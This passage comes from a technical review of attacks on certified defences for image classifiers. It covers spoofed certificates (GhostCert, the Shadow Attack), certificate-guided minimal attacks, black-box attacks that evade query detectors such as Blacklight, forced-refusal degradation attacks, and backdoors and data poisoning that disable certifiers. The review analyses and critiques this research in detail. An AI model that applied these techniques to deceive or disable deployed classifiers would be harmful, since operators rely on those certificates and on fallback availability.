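| 2/255 | 8 large | 46% | 50% |
| 8/255 | 9 small | 28% | 33% |
| 8/255 | 8 large | 29% | 33% |

On average, then, attacked pictures received certificates for wrong labels slightly more often than unaltered pictures received them for correct ones. The paper's text instead gives the attack's success rate at a budget of 2/255 as roughly 15%, whereas the published error rates imply about half, and at least 34% even for the most resistant network. The table's figures are more detailed and probably more reliable, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution.

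The table also does not separate out pictures that the networks mislabelled before the attack. If such a picture has a certificate, it counts as a success with little or no alteration, so the last column may overstate what the attack achieved.

With the ordinary classification loss, which rewards a wrong label but not a certificate, the attacker's error was roughly 50% higher on average. At a budget of 8/255, this increase would raise the error from about 67% to about 100%, leaving almost no spoofed certificates.

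### GhostCert

The Shadow Attack changes the whole picture. In 2026, Vo, Haq and colleagues asked in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* whether an attacker could spoof certificates with much smaller changes. Their attack, GhostCert, again keeps the change within a fixed ℓ2 budget and alters only the parts of a picture that matter most to the classifier.

To find those parts, the attacker runs Segment Anything, a general-purpose model that divides a picture into regions along visible edges, and computes a saliency map showing which pixels contributed most to the classifier's decision. GhostCert scores each region by how much saliency it contains relative to its size and keeps the five with the highest scores. It then runs PGD on noisy copies of the picture, changing only the pixels in those regions. The region borders follow the edges of objects, where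 a viewer is less likely to notice a change.

A small test on 20 pictures suggests that the choice of regions matters less than the loss over noisy copies when the attacker accepts any wrong label. At the largest budget, GhostCert caused a wrong label for 90% of the pictures, and so did a version that altered a random half of the pixels. Choosing regions seemed to help when the attacker wanted one particular wrong label. GhostCert then succeeded on 30% of the pictures and the random version on 5%, but with 20 pictures that is a difference of only five successes.

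### A change ten times the certified radius

One published example shows how such a large change can escape notice. The smoothed classifier labelled the original picture correctly with a certified radius of 0.40. After GhostCert made a change of ℓ2 length 4, the classifier gave a wrong label with a radius of 1.23. The smallest possible change for this pair of radii is 0.40 + 1.23 = 1.63, so the attack used about two and a half times the minimum. For the same picture, the Shadow Attack needed a change of length 13.28 to obtain a radius of 1.14.

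A change of length 4 is ten times the certified radius, which sounds conspicuous. But spreading it evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour picture gives

4 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0103

per value on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.6 of 255 brightness levels. GhostCert concentrates the change in part of the picture, so the altered pixels move further. If the chosen regions covered a quarter of the picture, the average there would be about 5.3 levels, which is still faint. The Shadow Attack's change averages 8.7 levels over the whole picture and relies on smoothness to stay inconspicuous.

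The change is also far smaller than the noise that the certifier adds. At σ = 0.5, each noisy copy differs from the picture by an ℓ2 distance of about 0.5 × √150,528, or 194, almost fifty times the length of the attack. The attack still works because the noise points in a random direction. Along the direction in which the attacker moved the picture, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.5, while the attack shifts every noisy copy by 4, or eight standard deviations. Tiny changes to single pixels add up to this shift, as in the linear example of Goodfellow and colleagues.

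The spoofed radius of 1.23 is probably no accident. The certifier in these experiments took 1,000 votes per picture at a failure rate of 0.001. When all the votes agree, the formula of Cohen and colleagues for the largest obtainable radius gives

0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.001^(1/1000)) ≈ 1.23

at σ = 0.5. If that was the noise level in this example, all 1,000 noisy copies received the same wrong label, and no unaltered picture could have obtained a larger radius from that certifier.

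### Success rates and refusals

For each combination of model and noise level, Vo and colleagues attacked 100 ImageNet pictures that the model had labelled correctly and certified. They used ℓ2 budgets from 2 to 10 and compared GhostCert with the Shadow Attack, both in its original form and with the same limits on length. They tested three kinds of smoothed classifier:

- **A single ResNet-50.** GhostCert succeeded more often than the Shadow Attack at all three noise levels, and its spoofed radii usually matched or exceeded the radii of the original pictures.
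- **An ensemble of three ResNet-50 networks, which averages their scores before each vote.** At σ = 0.25, GhostCert caused a wrong label for nearly 100% of pictures, while the Shadow Attack levelled off at about 40%. When the attacker had to reach one particular wrong label, the rates were over 80% and just over 20%.
- **DensePure, a transformer with a diffusion model that first removes the noise.** At σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded on 30% to 100% of pictures, depending on the budget, and the Shadow Attack on 30% to 65%. The two attacks obtained similar radii. Vo and colleagues still consider this the most effective of the defences they tested.

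These success rates do not all measure spoofing. For attacks that may end in any wrong label, Vo and colleagues count every misclassified picture as a success and report the average radius separately. A wrong label with a radius of 0.01 therefore counts as much as one with a radius of 1.23, so the rate of nearly 100% does not show how often an attacker would pass an operator's minimum radius. An attack aimed at a chosen label succeeds only if the picture receives that label and a certificate. The rate of over 80% for these attacks is better evidence for spoofing, though it too includes certificates of any size.

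More noise made the attacks harder. Against the ensemble at σ = 1.0, the spoofed radii fell below those of the original pictures. This fits the way smoothing works, which in effect measures distance in multiples of σ. A change of length 4 is 16σ at σ = 0.25 but only 4σ at σ = 1.0. In the Shadow Attack experiment at σ = 1.0, the original ImageNet pictures had an average radius of 1.04. At the lowest budget of 2, a picture with that radius cannot yield a spoofed radius above 0.96.

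Many attacks aimed at a chosen label made the certifier abstain. The table gives the share of images on which GhostCert made the single ResNet-50 abstain.

| ℓ2 budget | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 84% | 8% |
| 4 | 20% | 68% | 12% |
| 6 | 16% | 52% | 21% |
| 8 | 4% | 38% | 34% |
| 10 | 2% | 45% | 45% |

The certifier had certified every one of these pictures before the attack, so the attack must have caused nearly all the abstentions. A picture being moved from one label to another probably passes through a region where no label has a clear majority, and the certifier abstains if the attack's budget runs out there. A budget of 10 gets most pictures through this region at σ = 0.25 but leaves almost half of them in it at σ = 1.0. With a budget of 2 at σ = 0.5, GhostCert made the certifier abstain on 84% of pictures, compared with 8% for the Shadow Attack under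 the same limit. GhostCert was not designed to cause abstentions, so an attack designed for that purpose might cause more.

### What the certificates still guarantee

Although both papers' titles refer to "breaking" certified defences, both papers concede that the certificates remain true. *Breaking certified defenses* calls them "still technically correct", and Vo and colleagues describe their attack as a cautionary tale. In the example above, the certificate holds because the original picture is at a distance of 4, well outside the spoofed radius of 1.23. The attacks also leave certified accuracy unchanged, since they work only outside the certified radius.

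A defender can therefore reply that the attacker broke the rules of the threat model. An attacker with no limits could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a fox, and the classifier would be right to certify "fox". The reply fails only if people still see a dog after the alteration, so how much these attacks matter depends on how visible their changes are.

The evidence that people would overlook GhostCert's changes is weaker than the evidence on radii. Vo and colleagues showed online workers pairs of attacked pictures, one made by GhostCert and one by the Shadow Attack, and asked which looked more natural. GhostCert won 74% of the comparisons at a budget of 2, 69% at 4, and between 58% and 62% at the higher budgets. Its changes are therefore less noticeable than the Shadow Attack's, but the workers did not compare attacked pictures with originals, so the study does not establish that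 people would overlook them. At small budgets, a casual viewer would plausibly notice nothing, given the calculated change of 2.6 brightness levels and the published examples. At a budget of 10, the average change over the whole picture is 6.6 levels, and more within the altered regions.

If the changes do pass unnoticed, the attacks show that a large radius is not a reliable sign of a correct label, although certificates are commonly used that way. By definition, a certificate cannot show whether someone has altered the input, but wrong labels with large radii could still have been rare near ordinary pictures, or hard to find. In these experiments, an attacker with white-box access to the image classifiers could find them for many pictures.

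Requiring a larger radius helps less than the inequality might suggest. In GhostCert's published example, the spoofed certificate appears to have the largest radius the certifier could issue, so any threshold that rejected it would also reject every unaltered picture. Even a modest threshold would reject the original picture, which has a radius of 0.40. Taking 100,000 votes instead of 1,000 would raise the largest possible radius from 1.23 to about 1.9, but a change of length 4 would allow a spoofed radius of up to 3.6. In the experiments, heavier noise made spoofing harder but, as usual, reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures.

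## Using the certified radius to find smaller attacks

A spoofing attacker moves an input well past the decision boundary so that the wrong label gets a large radius. An attacker who wants a wrong label without a certificate instead looks for the smallest change that works, because smaller changes are harder to notice. The certified radius R of the original input helps with this search too, because no change shorter than R can succeed and the attacker can skip them all. Cullen and colleagues used this fact to build the Certification Aware Attack in *Et Tu Certifications*.

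### Stepping out and stepping back

The attacker targets a smoothed classifier. At each step, the attacker runs the certifier on the current image to get the image's label and certified radius r.

While the label is still correct, the attacker moves the picture by (1 + δ)r in the direction that most reduces the correct label's lead in the vote. The researchers tried values of δ from 0.01 to 0.1, so the step ends just outside the region where an attack cannot succeed. Once the label is wrong, the attacker moves the picture back towards the original by (1 − δ)r, where r is now the radius around the altered picture. Every picture within that radius gets the same wrong label, so the smaller change still fools the classifier. The attacker then certifies the new picture and steps back again.

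A linear classifier with two input values shows both stages. Suppose that it computes the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and gives label A if the score is positive and label B if it is negative. The original input is (3, 4), and its distance from the boundary is its score divided by the length of the weight vector (3, 4):

(3·3 + 4·4 − 5) / √(3² + 4²) = 20 / 5 = 4

For a linear classifier, the smoothing formula of Cohen and colleagues gives exactly this distance if the vote shares are exact. With δ = 0.01, the attacker steps 4.04 straight towards the boundary, to (0.576, 0.768), where the score is −0.2 and the label is B.

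An attacker who took two steps of length 3 instead would end up at (−0.6, −0.8), a distance of 6 from the original. The score there is −10, so the boundary is 2 away and the wrong label has a certified radius of 2. The attacker can safely step back by 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, which shortens the change to 4.02. A second step back shortens it to 4.0002, and no successful attack can be shorter than 4. A step back can't restore the correct label, because the two certified balls never overlap.

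Certificates for neural networks usually cover only part of the distance to the boundary. If they covered half of it, each outward step would cross about half of the remaining distance, and the attack would approach the boundary without reaching it. The attack therefore has a minimum step length. With a minimum of 1/255, the shortest the researchers tried, the attack in this example would need about ten steps to cross a boundary at a distance of 4. The attack also has a maximum step length, which in their tests had the most influence on the trade-off between how often the attack succeeded and how small its changes were.

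Stepping back shortens a change but does not correct its direction. If the attacker in the linear example had moved at 30° to the shortest route, stepping back would end at a distance of 4/cos 30°, or about 4.62, instead of 4. The attack also keeps the first wrong label it finds, since every step back stays inside a region with that label. On ImageNet, a region with one of the other 998 wrong labels might be closer.

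The outward steps require white-box access because the attacker needs the gradient of the vote. Votes change in jumps and have no useful gradient, so the attack replaces each one with a smooth approximation and averages the results over the noisy copies.

### How much smaller the attacks are

Cullen and colleagues compared their Certification Aware Attack with PGD and three other established attacks at two noise levels. They tried many settings for their own attack and for PGD. Among the settings that succeeded on more than 90% of pictures, they chose the one whose changes came closest to the certified radius. If no setting did, they chose the one that succeeded most often. Each table cell gives the Certification Aware Attack first and PGD second. The excess is the percentage by which the change was longer than the picture's certified radius.

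| Test set and noise | Success rate | Median ℓ2 size | Median excess over radius | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, σ = 0.5 | 90% / 91% | 2.02 / 2.17 | 82% / 96% | 0.34 s / 2.04 s |
| MNIST, σ = 1.0 | 97% / 99% | 2.23 / 2.62 | 90% / 123% | 1.22 s / 2.03 s |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 91% / 92% | 0.83 / 0.92 | 56% / 72% | 0.53 s / 2.17 s |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | 96% / 99% | 1.26 / 1.46 | 56% / 77% | 0.86 s / 2.15 s |
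| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 63% / 82% | 1.14 / 2.05 | 127% / 211% | 4.49 s / 51.46 s |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 52% / 91% | 1.43 / 3.42 | 157% / 188% | 5.21 s / 50.49 s |

The CIFAR-10 results are the easiest to interpret because the Certification Aware Attack and PGD succeeded about equally often. At σ = 0.5, the Certification Aware Attack made changes about 10% smaller than PGD's in a quarter of the time. It also found the smallest change of any attack tested for 87% of pictures, compared with 4% for PGD. The other attacks made much larger changes. AutoAttack, a widely used combination of several attacks, took 28 seconds per picture and made changes with a median length of 4.00. DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as if it were linear, took only 0.08 seconds, but its median was 2.44.

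The advantage looks much larger in the ImageNet medians, but those medians cover different sets of pictures. The researchers computed each one over successful attacks only, and at σ = 1.0 their attack succeeded on 52% of pictures while PGD succeeded on 91%. Suppose both attacks found equally small changes when they succeeded, but one failed on the harder pictures. Among 100 pictures ranked from easiest to hardest, the median over the easiest 52 falls near the 26th picture and the median over the easiest 91 near the 46th, so the attack that failed more often would appear to make smaller changes.

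Dividing each change by the picture's certified radius partly corrects for this difference in difficulty. At σ = 1.0 on ImageNet, the typical change was 2.57 times the radius for the Certification Aware Attack and 2.88 times for PGD. The correction reduces the Certification Aware Attack's advantage from 58% to 11%, close to the figure for CIFAR-10.

Further tests on CIFAR-10 give another reason for caution, because whether the Certification Aware Attack looked better than PGD depended on the measure. The networks were trained with MACER, a method that rewards large certified radii, but their radii were about ten times smaller than those in the main experiments. At σ = 1.0, the Certification Aware Attack's median change was smaller than PGD's (1.38 against 2.86), but it succeeded on 59% of pictures, while PGD succeeded on 98%. Relative to the certified radius, its changes were about four times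 as long as PGD's. At σ = 0.5, its changes were again smaller by the median but larger relative to the radius, though the contrast was weaker.

According to the abstract, the attack finds the smallest adversarial examples "74% more often than comparable attacks". This figure is probably in percentage points, since the attack's rate was on average about 70 points higher than PGD's across the six experiments. The attack found the smallest change more than six times as often as PGD.

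The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the certificates. PGD, as the researchers ran it, takes steps of a fixed length and never steps back. An attacker could follow PGD with a binary search along the line between the original picture and the altered one, testing only whether the label is wrong at each midpoint. In the linear example, nine tests would shorten a change of length 6 to within about 0.01 of the minimum without any certificate. Adding this search to PGD would show whether the radius itself is valuable or most of the gain comes from having a second stage.

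A small experiment used interval bound propagation instead of smoothing. The researchers attacked a four-layer MNIST network, compared their attack only with PGD, and again found that using the certificate helped. They say they did not fully tune either attack, so the result is evidence that the idea carries over to another kind of certificate, but it gives little indication of how much the idea helps. As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication or a direct rebuttal of the attack.

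### Measuring how conservative certificates are

The attack is also useful to people who design certificates, because a smaller adversarial example lowers the upper bound on the distance to the nearest one. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, PGD's typical result places the nearest adversarial example between 1 and 1.72 times the certified radius. The Certification Aware Attack lowers the upper end to 1.56. It provides no upper bound for images on which it fails to find an adversarial example.

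The remaining gap could come from a conservative certificate or from an attack that missed a smaller change. The smoothing radius is already the largest that the vote shares can guarantee, so extending it would require more information about the network. The gap was wider on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, even though MNIST is usually considered the easier dataset. Cullen and colleagues suggest that MNIST's simple digits may be harder to attack, which would leave the attack's upper bound too high.

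They also found that the percentage excess was largest for pictures with a narrow majority in the vote, and took this as a sign that certificates could improve there. But some of the pattern follows from arithmetic, because a narrow majority gives a radius close to 0, and even a small change is a large percentage of a small radius.

### Whether publishing certificates helps attackers

*Et Tu Certifications* concludes that releasing certificates can reduce security, and calls their protection "illusory" if an attacker knows or can reconstruct them. The second claim is too strong, because a sound certificate still rules out every attack inside its radius. Even the smallest attacks in the table typically exceeded the radius by more than 50%.

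The experiments do not directly test whether publishing certificates reduces security. The PGD attackers and the certificate-based attackers both had white-box access, and they differed in whether they used the radius, not in whether the defender had published it. An attacker with the weights can run the certifier themselves, and the Certification Aware Attack has to do so at every step because it needs the radii of altered pictures that the defender has never seen. A published certificate for the original picture would save this attacker only the first of many computations.

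Two attacks from 2023 use radii that the attackers compute themselves for a different purpose. In *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models*, Qu, Li and Wang (2023) attacked networks that label every pixel of a picture, for example as road or pedestrian. Their attacker computes a certified radius for each pixel's label and gives pixels with small radii more weight in the loss. This directs a fixed budget towards the labels that seem easiest to change. They report that their method reduced the share of correctly labelled pixels by up to about 50% more than ordinary PGD.

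*Turning Strengths into Weaknesses* (Wang, Pang and Dong, 2023) applied the same weighting to graph neural networks, which classify nodes such as the accounts in a social network. The attacker adds or removes links, so a node's certificate covers a number of changed links instead of a distance. Both papers claim to be the first to use certified robustness for an attack, though *Breaking certified defenses* had exploited certifiers in 2020 to produce spoofed certificates. The weighting is a rule of thumb, because a small radius may mean that a label is easy to change or that the certificate is conservative.

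Withholding certificates matters more when attackers can only query the system. If the system returns only a label, the attacker learns little from a small change to the input until the label flips. If it also returns a radius, the attacker can try many small changes and keep those that reduce the radius. Qu and colleagues demonstrated a similar attack that uses confidence scores both to estimate the gradient, with two queries per round, and to compute the certified radii.

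Hiding the radius achieves little if the system still reports vote shares. An attacker who knows σ can use the smoothing formula to calculate the radius from them, and one who doesn't can guess σ. Cullen and colleagues found that under some conditions their attack still produced smaller changes than competing attacks when the guess was 50% too high. They conclude that a system must release only its predicted labels. An attacker could still train a substitute network and attack that, but this would take more work.

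This advice has a drawback, since users often want some indication of how reliable a prediction is. An operator can still use certificates internally to decide which predictions to return, but each refusal then reveals that the radius was below the required minimum.

It is uncertain how much keeping the certified radii secret would improve security. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, using the radii reduces the median attack size from 0.92 to 0.83. Spread over the whole picture, that is a drop from about 4.2 to 3.8 brightness levels per pixel value, a difference hardly any viewer would notice. The time saved could matter more to someone attacking many pictures. Secrecy could plausibly help protect systems that attackers can only query, but *Et Tu Certifications* does not test this by comparing the same attacker's results with labels alone and with both labels and radii.

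### Attacks with a guaranteed success rate

An attacker can use the mathematics of smoothing even against a system that returns only labels. In *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed an attack in which the attacker adds the noise. The attacker searches for a centre x′ such that random noise around x′ produces a wrong label with at least a chosen probability p, rather than for a single altered picture.

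By default, the attacker sends 50 noisy copies of x′ to the system and counts the wrong labels. The attacker uses this count to calculate a standard lower confidence bound, q, so the true probability of a wrong label is unlikely to be less than q. If q is at least p, the attacker has found a suitable centre and can try to move it closer to the original picture.

The worst-case argument behind the smoothing certificate shows how far the centre can safely move. The probability of a wrong label stays at p or above as long as the length d of the move satisfies

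d ≤ σ (Φ⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(p))

With σ = 0.25, q = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the centre can move by 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. This is the certified radius for q = 0.9, with "any wrong label" in place of the winning label. An attacker who accepts a success rate of only p = 0.1 can move the centre by 0.64. After each move, the attacker sends new noisy copies, updates q and tries to move again.

To find a starting point, the attacker can pick random pictures until one qualifies, then do a binary search towards the original. A more efficient method distorts the original so that a separate, publicly available network extracts very different features from it, in the hope that this will mislead the target too. The attacker then moves the centre roughly towards the original while steering away from the noisy copies that still received the correct label, since these indicate where the boundary lies.

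Once the search ends, the attacker can generate any number of altered pictures without testing them on the target, and each has at least probability p of succeeding. This guarantee depends on the confidence bound and on the target staying the same. In the main experiments p was only 10%, but with 20 pictures the attacker has at least an 88% chance that one or more will succeed.

The attack's randomness helped it evade defences that detect suspicious queries. One such defence, Blacklight, checks for sequences of similar inputs, which most query attacks produce as they gradually adjust a picture. On ImageNet, Blacklight detected each rival attack at least 99.9% of the time but never detected Hong and colleagues' attack, which lowered the classifier's accuracy from 67.9% to 1.4% using an average of 148 queries per picture.

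Another defence adds random noise to every input picture so that attackers get unreliable answers. It reduced the average success rate of the rival attacks on ImageNet from 69% to 25%, but the new attack still succeeded 99% of the time. The defender's noise combines with the attacker's own noise. If their standard deviations are 0.02 and 0.025, the combined noise has a standard deviation of about 0.032, and the attacker's measurements already include it.

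These successes required large changes to the images. The ImageNet attack with 148 queries had an average ℓ2 length of 13.74, about ten times the medians for the Certification Aware Attack. However, the two attacks faced different classifiers, and the query attacker had far less information. At σ = 0.025, the noise changes each pixel value by about 6 brightness levels. With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, the attacker obtained a guarantee for 99.6% of ImageNet images, but the average length rose to 87. That noise has a standard deviation of 64 brightness levels, which any viewer would notice. Hong and colleagues suggest removing visible noise afterwards with a diffusion model.

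Stronger noise also changes what the guarantee means. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the centre was 0.43 from the original on average, while the finished pictures were 19.4 away. Nearly all of the change was random noise, so the result mainly shows that an ordinary network cannot classify very noisy pictures.

A defender can exploit this dependence on noise. Hong and colleagues trained a second network to recognise noisy inputs, and it detected 99% of them at σ = 0.5 but fewer than 1% at σ = 0.025. They also trained a network to remove the noise before classification. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, this increased the distance the attacker had to move the centre from 2.34 to 10.21, but the attacker could still guarantee a 90% success rate for 88% of pictures. None of the four defences in their main experiments was a smoothed classifier trained on noisy pictures, which would probably have been harder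 to attack.

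## Forcing a certified system to refuse

An attacker who cannot make a certified system give a wrong answer may still benefit from making it refuse to answer. A deployed system that refuses inputs it cannot certify at the required radius ε sends them to a fallback, such as a human operator. Mangal and colleagues consider only Lipschitz certifiers fast enough to check every input during deployment.

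*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) sorts fallbacks by what they sacrifice. Some, such as a simpler model or hand-written rules, still answer, but less well. If the main model is right 95% of the time and the fallback 70%, a system that refuses 2% of inputs has an overall accuracy of 94.5%, and one that refuses 90% has an overall accuracy of 72.5%.

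Other fallbacks preserve the quality of the answers but cost time or interrupt the service. A login system may deny access, a car may stop, or a person may take over. If a is the share of inputs refused, the average cost per input is

c_total = c_model + a · c_fallback

If a model takes 10 milliseconds per picture and a person takes 10 seconds for each one the model refuses, the average time per picture is 0.21 seconds at a refusal rate of 2%. At 90%, it is about 9 seconds, or 43 times as long.

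### Refusals from small changes

Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* that an attacker who stays within the budget, and so cannot change the label, may still be able to force a refusal. They call this a degradation attack.

Let D be the distance from an unaltered input to the nearest point with a different label, and suppose that the certifier is exact. The system then answers if D is at least ε. The attacker moves the input by ε straight towards that nearest point, which leaves a distance of D − ε. The system refuses if

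D − ε < ε, or equivalently D < 2ε

An attack that moves an input by at most ε cannot change its label if the input is more than ε from the decision boundary. If the distance is between ε and 2ε, the system normally answers but refuses under attack. Inputs at least 2ε from the boundary are immune, because every point within ε of the altered input lies within 2ε of the original, where the label is constant.

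Suppose again that inputs are points on a line and ε = 0.5. The original input is at 0, and the classifier's label changes from A to B at 0.8. The boundary is farther than ε from the input, so the system answers A. The attacker then moves the input to 0.5, which is 0.3 from the boundary, and the system refuses even though the classifier still outputs A. Any move of more than 0.3 toward the boundary would have been enough.

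The refusal may also be unnecessary. Suppose the nearest genuine input of class B is at 1.6. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 could move it only as far as 1.1, so the input received at 0.5 cannot be a disguised B. The system still refuses because the certifier checks for a change of label within 0.5 of the received input and has no information about where genuine inputs lie. Leino and colleagues therefore call all such checks over-cautious, including exact ones. They report that their attacks worked against leading certified defences.

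Four of the six researchers behind the degradation attack later co-wrote Mangal and colleagues' defence of certification. They acknowledge in a footnote that a failed check guarantees nothing and that an attacker can exploit failed checks to make the model less useful.

Conservative certifiers expose more inputs, since the certified radius R can be much smaller than D. But the factor of two carries over to the three main families of certificate:

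- With exact vote shares, moving an input by d lowers its smoothing radius by at most d.
- The Lipschitz radius has the same property, because the margin can shrink only at a limited rate.
- In interval bound propagation, the box of half-width ε around the altered input fits inside the box of half-width 2ε around the original, and narrower starting intervals never give wider bounds.

A certificate of radius 2ε on the original input therefore rules out a forced refusal, apart from sampling error in randomized smoothing. An operator can use this to calculate in advance the most damage an attack could do. The smoothed ResNet-50 of Zargarbashi and colleagues left 35% of ImageNet pictures uncertified at radius 0.25 and about 45% at radius 0.5. If a system requires a radius of 0.25, an attacker who can change every picture by up to 0.25 can raise the refusal rate from 35% to at most about 45%.

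A possible remedy, by the same arithmetic, is to train the classifier for a radius of 2ε and keep checking for ε, but this reduces accuracy. With randomized smoothing, the obvious way to double the radii is to double the noise, which lowered ordinary accuracy on ImageNet by 13 points in Cohen and colleagues' experiments.

The remedy also requires inputs with different labels to be at least 4ε apart, so that both can lie at least 2ε from the boundary. That is twice the separation that Mangal and colleagues assume in their theorem. The inputs at 0 and 1.6 in the example are too close together. The boundary is already halfway between them, 0.8 from each, so no classifier could place it 1.0 away from both.

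### Backdoors that cause refusals

Larger changes can also force refusals, as happened by accident with GhostCert. An attacker who can interfere with training doesn't need to compute a new change for each input. Lorenz and colleagues use a backdoor, a hidden response that a network learns in training and the attacker later activates by adding a fixed mark, called the trigger, to an input. Backdoors usually produce a wrong label chosen by the attacker, but this one makes the certifier fail.

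The first of two attackers trains the model and sells it to the victim, as a supplier might sell sign-recognition software to a carmaker. For pictures with the trigger, this attacker adds a term to the training loss that pushes the upper bound on some wrong label's score above the lower bound on the correct label's score. Other terms keep accuracy and certification high on pictures without the trigger.

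The second attacker can only add examples to the victim's training data. These equal 1% of the original dataset, and each has the trigger and a random label. The network cannot learn a consistent label for pictures with the trigger, so no label scores clearly higher than the rest, and the certifier cannot prove that the leading label stays ahead.

After deployment, either attacker adds the trigger to any input that the system should refuse. In the experiments, the trigger was a white 4 × 4 pixel square in the top left corner. The square changes those pixels by far more than ε, but it did not affect networks without the backdoor.

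Lorenz and colleagues tested small networks on MNIST and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The table gives the share of predictions that were certified, whether correct or not, first for a network without the backdoor and then for one with it. CROWN-IBP, which the Shadow Attack also targeted, is a training method based on bounds.

| Test set and ℓ∞ budget | Attacker's access | Training method | Unmarked pictures | Pictures with the trigger |
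|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.02 | Adds 1% of data | Ordinary | 87.5% → 86.6% | 88.3% → 15.6% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.02 | Adds 1% of data | Adversarial | 92.1% → 91.5% | 92.3% → 15.7% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.02 | Adds 1% of data | CROWN-IBP | 97.3% → 97.2% | 97.2% → 33.8% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.02 | Controls training | CROWN-IBP | 97.3% → 97.1% | 97.2% → 14.6% |
| GTSRB, ε = 0.005 | Adds 1% of data | Ordinary | 46.7% → 38.4% | 47.3% → 13.1% |
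| GTSRB, ε = 0.005 | Adds 1% of data | Adversarial | 62.5% → 56.4% | 63.1% → 17.5% |
| GTSRB, ε = 0.005 | Adds 1% of data | CROWN-IBP | 83.2% → 82.2% | 83.0% → 40.8% |

On MNIST, a victim who tested the network on unmarked pictures would see almost nothing wrong. The backdoor is easier to notice on GTSRB, where certification of unmarked pictures fell by 6 to 8 points under ordinary and adversarial training, but a victim with no clean network for comparison might still miss it.

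According to the abstract, poisoning 1% of the data causes a drop of up to 95 percentage points. In the detailed results, the attacker who controls training achieved that drop, using a version of the attack that also kept the labels correct. At ε = 0.05, the network classified 98.6% of triggered MNIST digits correctly on average, but the certifier certified none of them. Poisoned data alone caused a drop of at most 77 points in the main experiments. A separate series of runs, apparently with the same settings as the table's first row, left 3.5% of triggered pictures certified instead of 15.6%, so the effect seems to vary a good deal between training runs.

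In one MNIST experiment, poisoning meant to cause refusals instead produced spoofed certificates, which may be worse for the victim. With CROWN-IBP training at ε = 0.05, the certifier still certified 93.6% of triggered pictures after the poisoning. Accuracy on triggered pictures, averaged over the networks for all five budgets tested, was only 8.8%. Even if the other four networks got every picture wrong, this one could have labelled at most 44% correctly, so at least 49% of triggered pictures received a certificate for a wrong label. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that this kind of training rewards stable predictions so strongly that the network settles on arbitrary labels when the training labels are random.

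There is less evidence that the attack works on other certifiers and larger networks. The main certifier and DeepPoly, the second one tested, both propagate linear upper and lower bounds through the network, so their nearly identical results are unsurprising. Lorenz and colleagues expect similar backdoors to work against randomized smoothing but did not test this. On a larger traffic-sign network with six convolutional layers, the attack lowered the share of inputs certified at ε = 0.005 from 20% to 10%. Even without the attack, a system built on that network would have refused four out of five inputs.

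Three existing defences against backdoors did little to stop the attack:

- **Fine-pruning** removes neurons that are inactive on clean data, since a backdoor may depend on them, and then retrains the network briefly. After the removal of 75% of the neurons in one layer, the certifier certified 38% of triggered pictures, up from 15.6%, compared with 91% of unmarked ones.
- **Neural Cleanse** looks for a label that an unusually small change can produce on every picture. The attack favours no label, so the search found nothing.
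- **Trojan network detection** looks for inputs that strongly raise particular output scores. Here all the scores changed by similar amounts.

The last two defences look for signs of a preferred wrong label, so their failure says little about detectors designed for this attack.

### Poisoned data that shrinks certified radii

Unlike a backdoor, which needs a trigger on each input, the attack in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) needs no access to the system after training. The attacker slightly alters the training pictures of one class and leaves their labels correct, so a person checking the data would see nothing wrong. On CIFAR-10, no pixel value changed by more than 0.03, or about 8 brightness levels.

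The attacker solves two nested optimisation problems. The inner one simulates the victim training a network on the clean and altered pictures together. The outer one adjusts the alterations to minimise that network's average certified radius on the chosen class.

The table gives results for ship pictures in CIFAR-10 with smoothing noise σ = 0.25. Misclassified and refused pictures count as radius 0 in the average. SmoothAdv trains the network on adversarial examples made for the smoothed classifier, and MACER directly rewards large radii.

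| Victim's training method | Average certified radius | Correct, with a radius above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy pictures | 0.52 → 0.06 | 86% → 27% |
| MACER | 0.59 → 0.38 | 84% → 72% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.50 → 0.27 | 79% → 56% |

The average radius for ships is 0.06, so at most 24% of them can have a correct label and a radius of at least 0.25, because a larger share would push the average above 0.06. A system that required a radius of 0.25 would refuse or mislabel at least 76% of ships, even without any attack on the incoming pictures.

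These smaller radii reflect a real loss of robustness. For the network trained on noisy pictures, the average change PGD needed to fool the smoothed classifier on ships fell from 1.75 to 0.13. As a control, Mehra and colleagues blended a faint watermark into the training pictures, with the same limit on the change to any pixel, and the average radius fell only to 0.47.

The paper summarises the effect as a reduction of more than 30% in the certified radii. All its CIFAR-10 results support this, but in four of the nine MNIST results the reduction was between 25% and 27%. The experiments leave out ImageNet because the nested optimisation would have taken too much computation. The attacker does not need to know the victim's exact training method, since images altered to harm one method also reduced the radii under the other two.

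### Whether a refusal is a safe outcome

A defender can answer that these systems refuse by design. A degradation attack gives the user no wrong label, and the guarantee against attackers within the budget still holds. This is a good answer for some uses. If a login system asks for a password when it cannot verify a face, an attacker gains little by forcing it to refuse.

Common measures of robustness favour the defender because they don't treat a refusal under attack as an error. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021), for example, counts a refusal as an error only on unaltered inputs. The paper notes that a classifier that always refuses has zero error under attack and the maximum error on unaltered inputs. Using both measures penalises a system that refuses too readily, but neither counts a forced refusal, which occurs on an attacked input and involves no wrong label.

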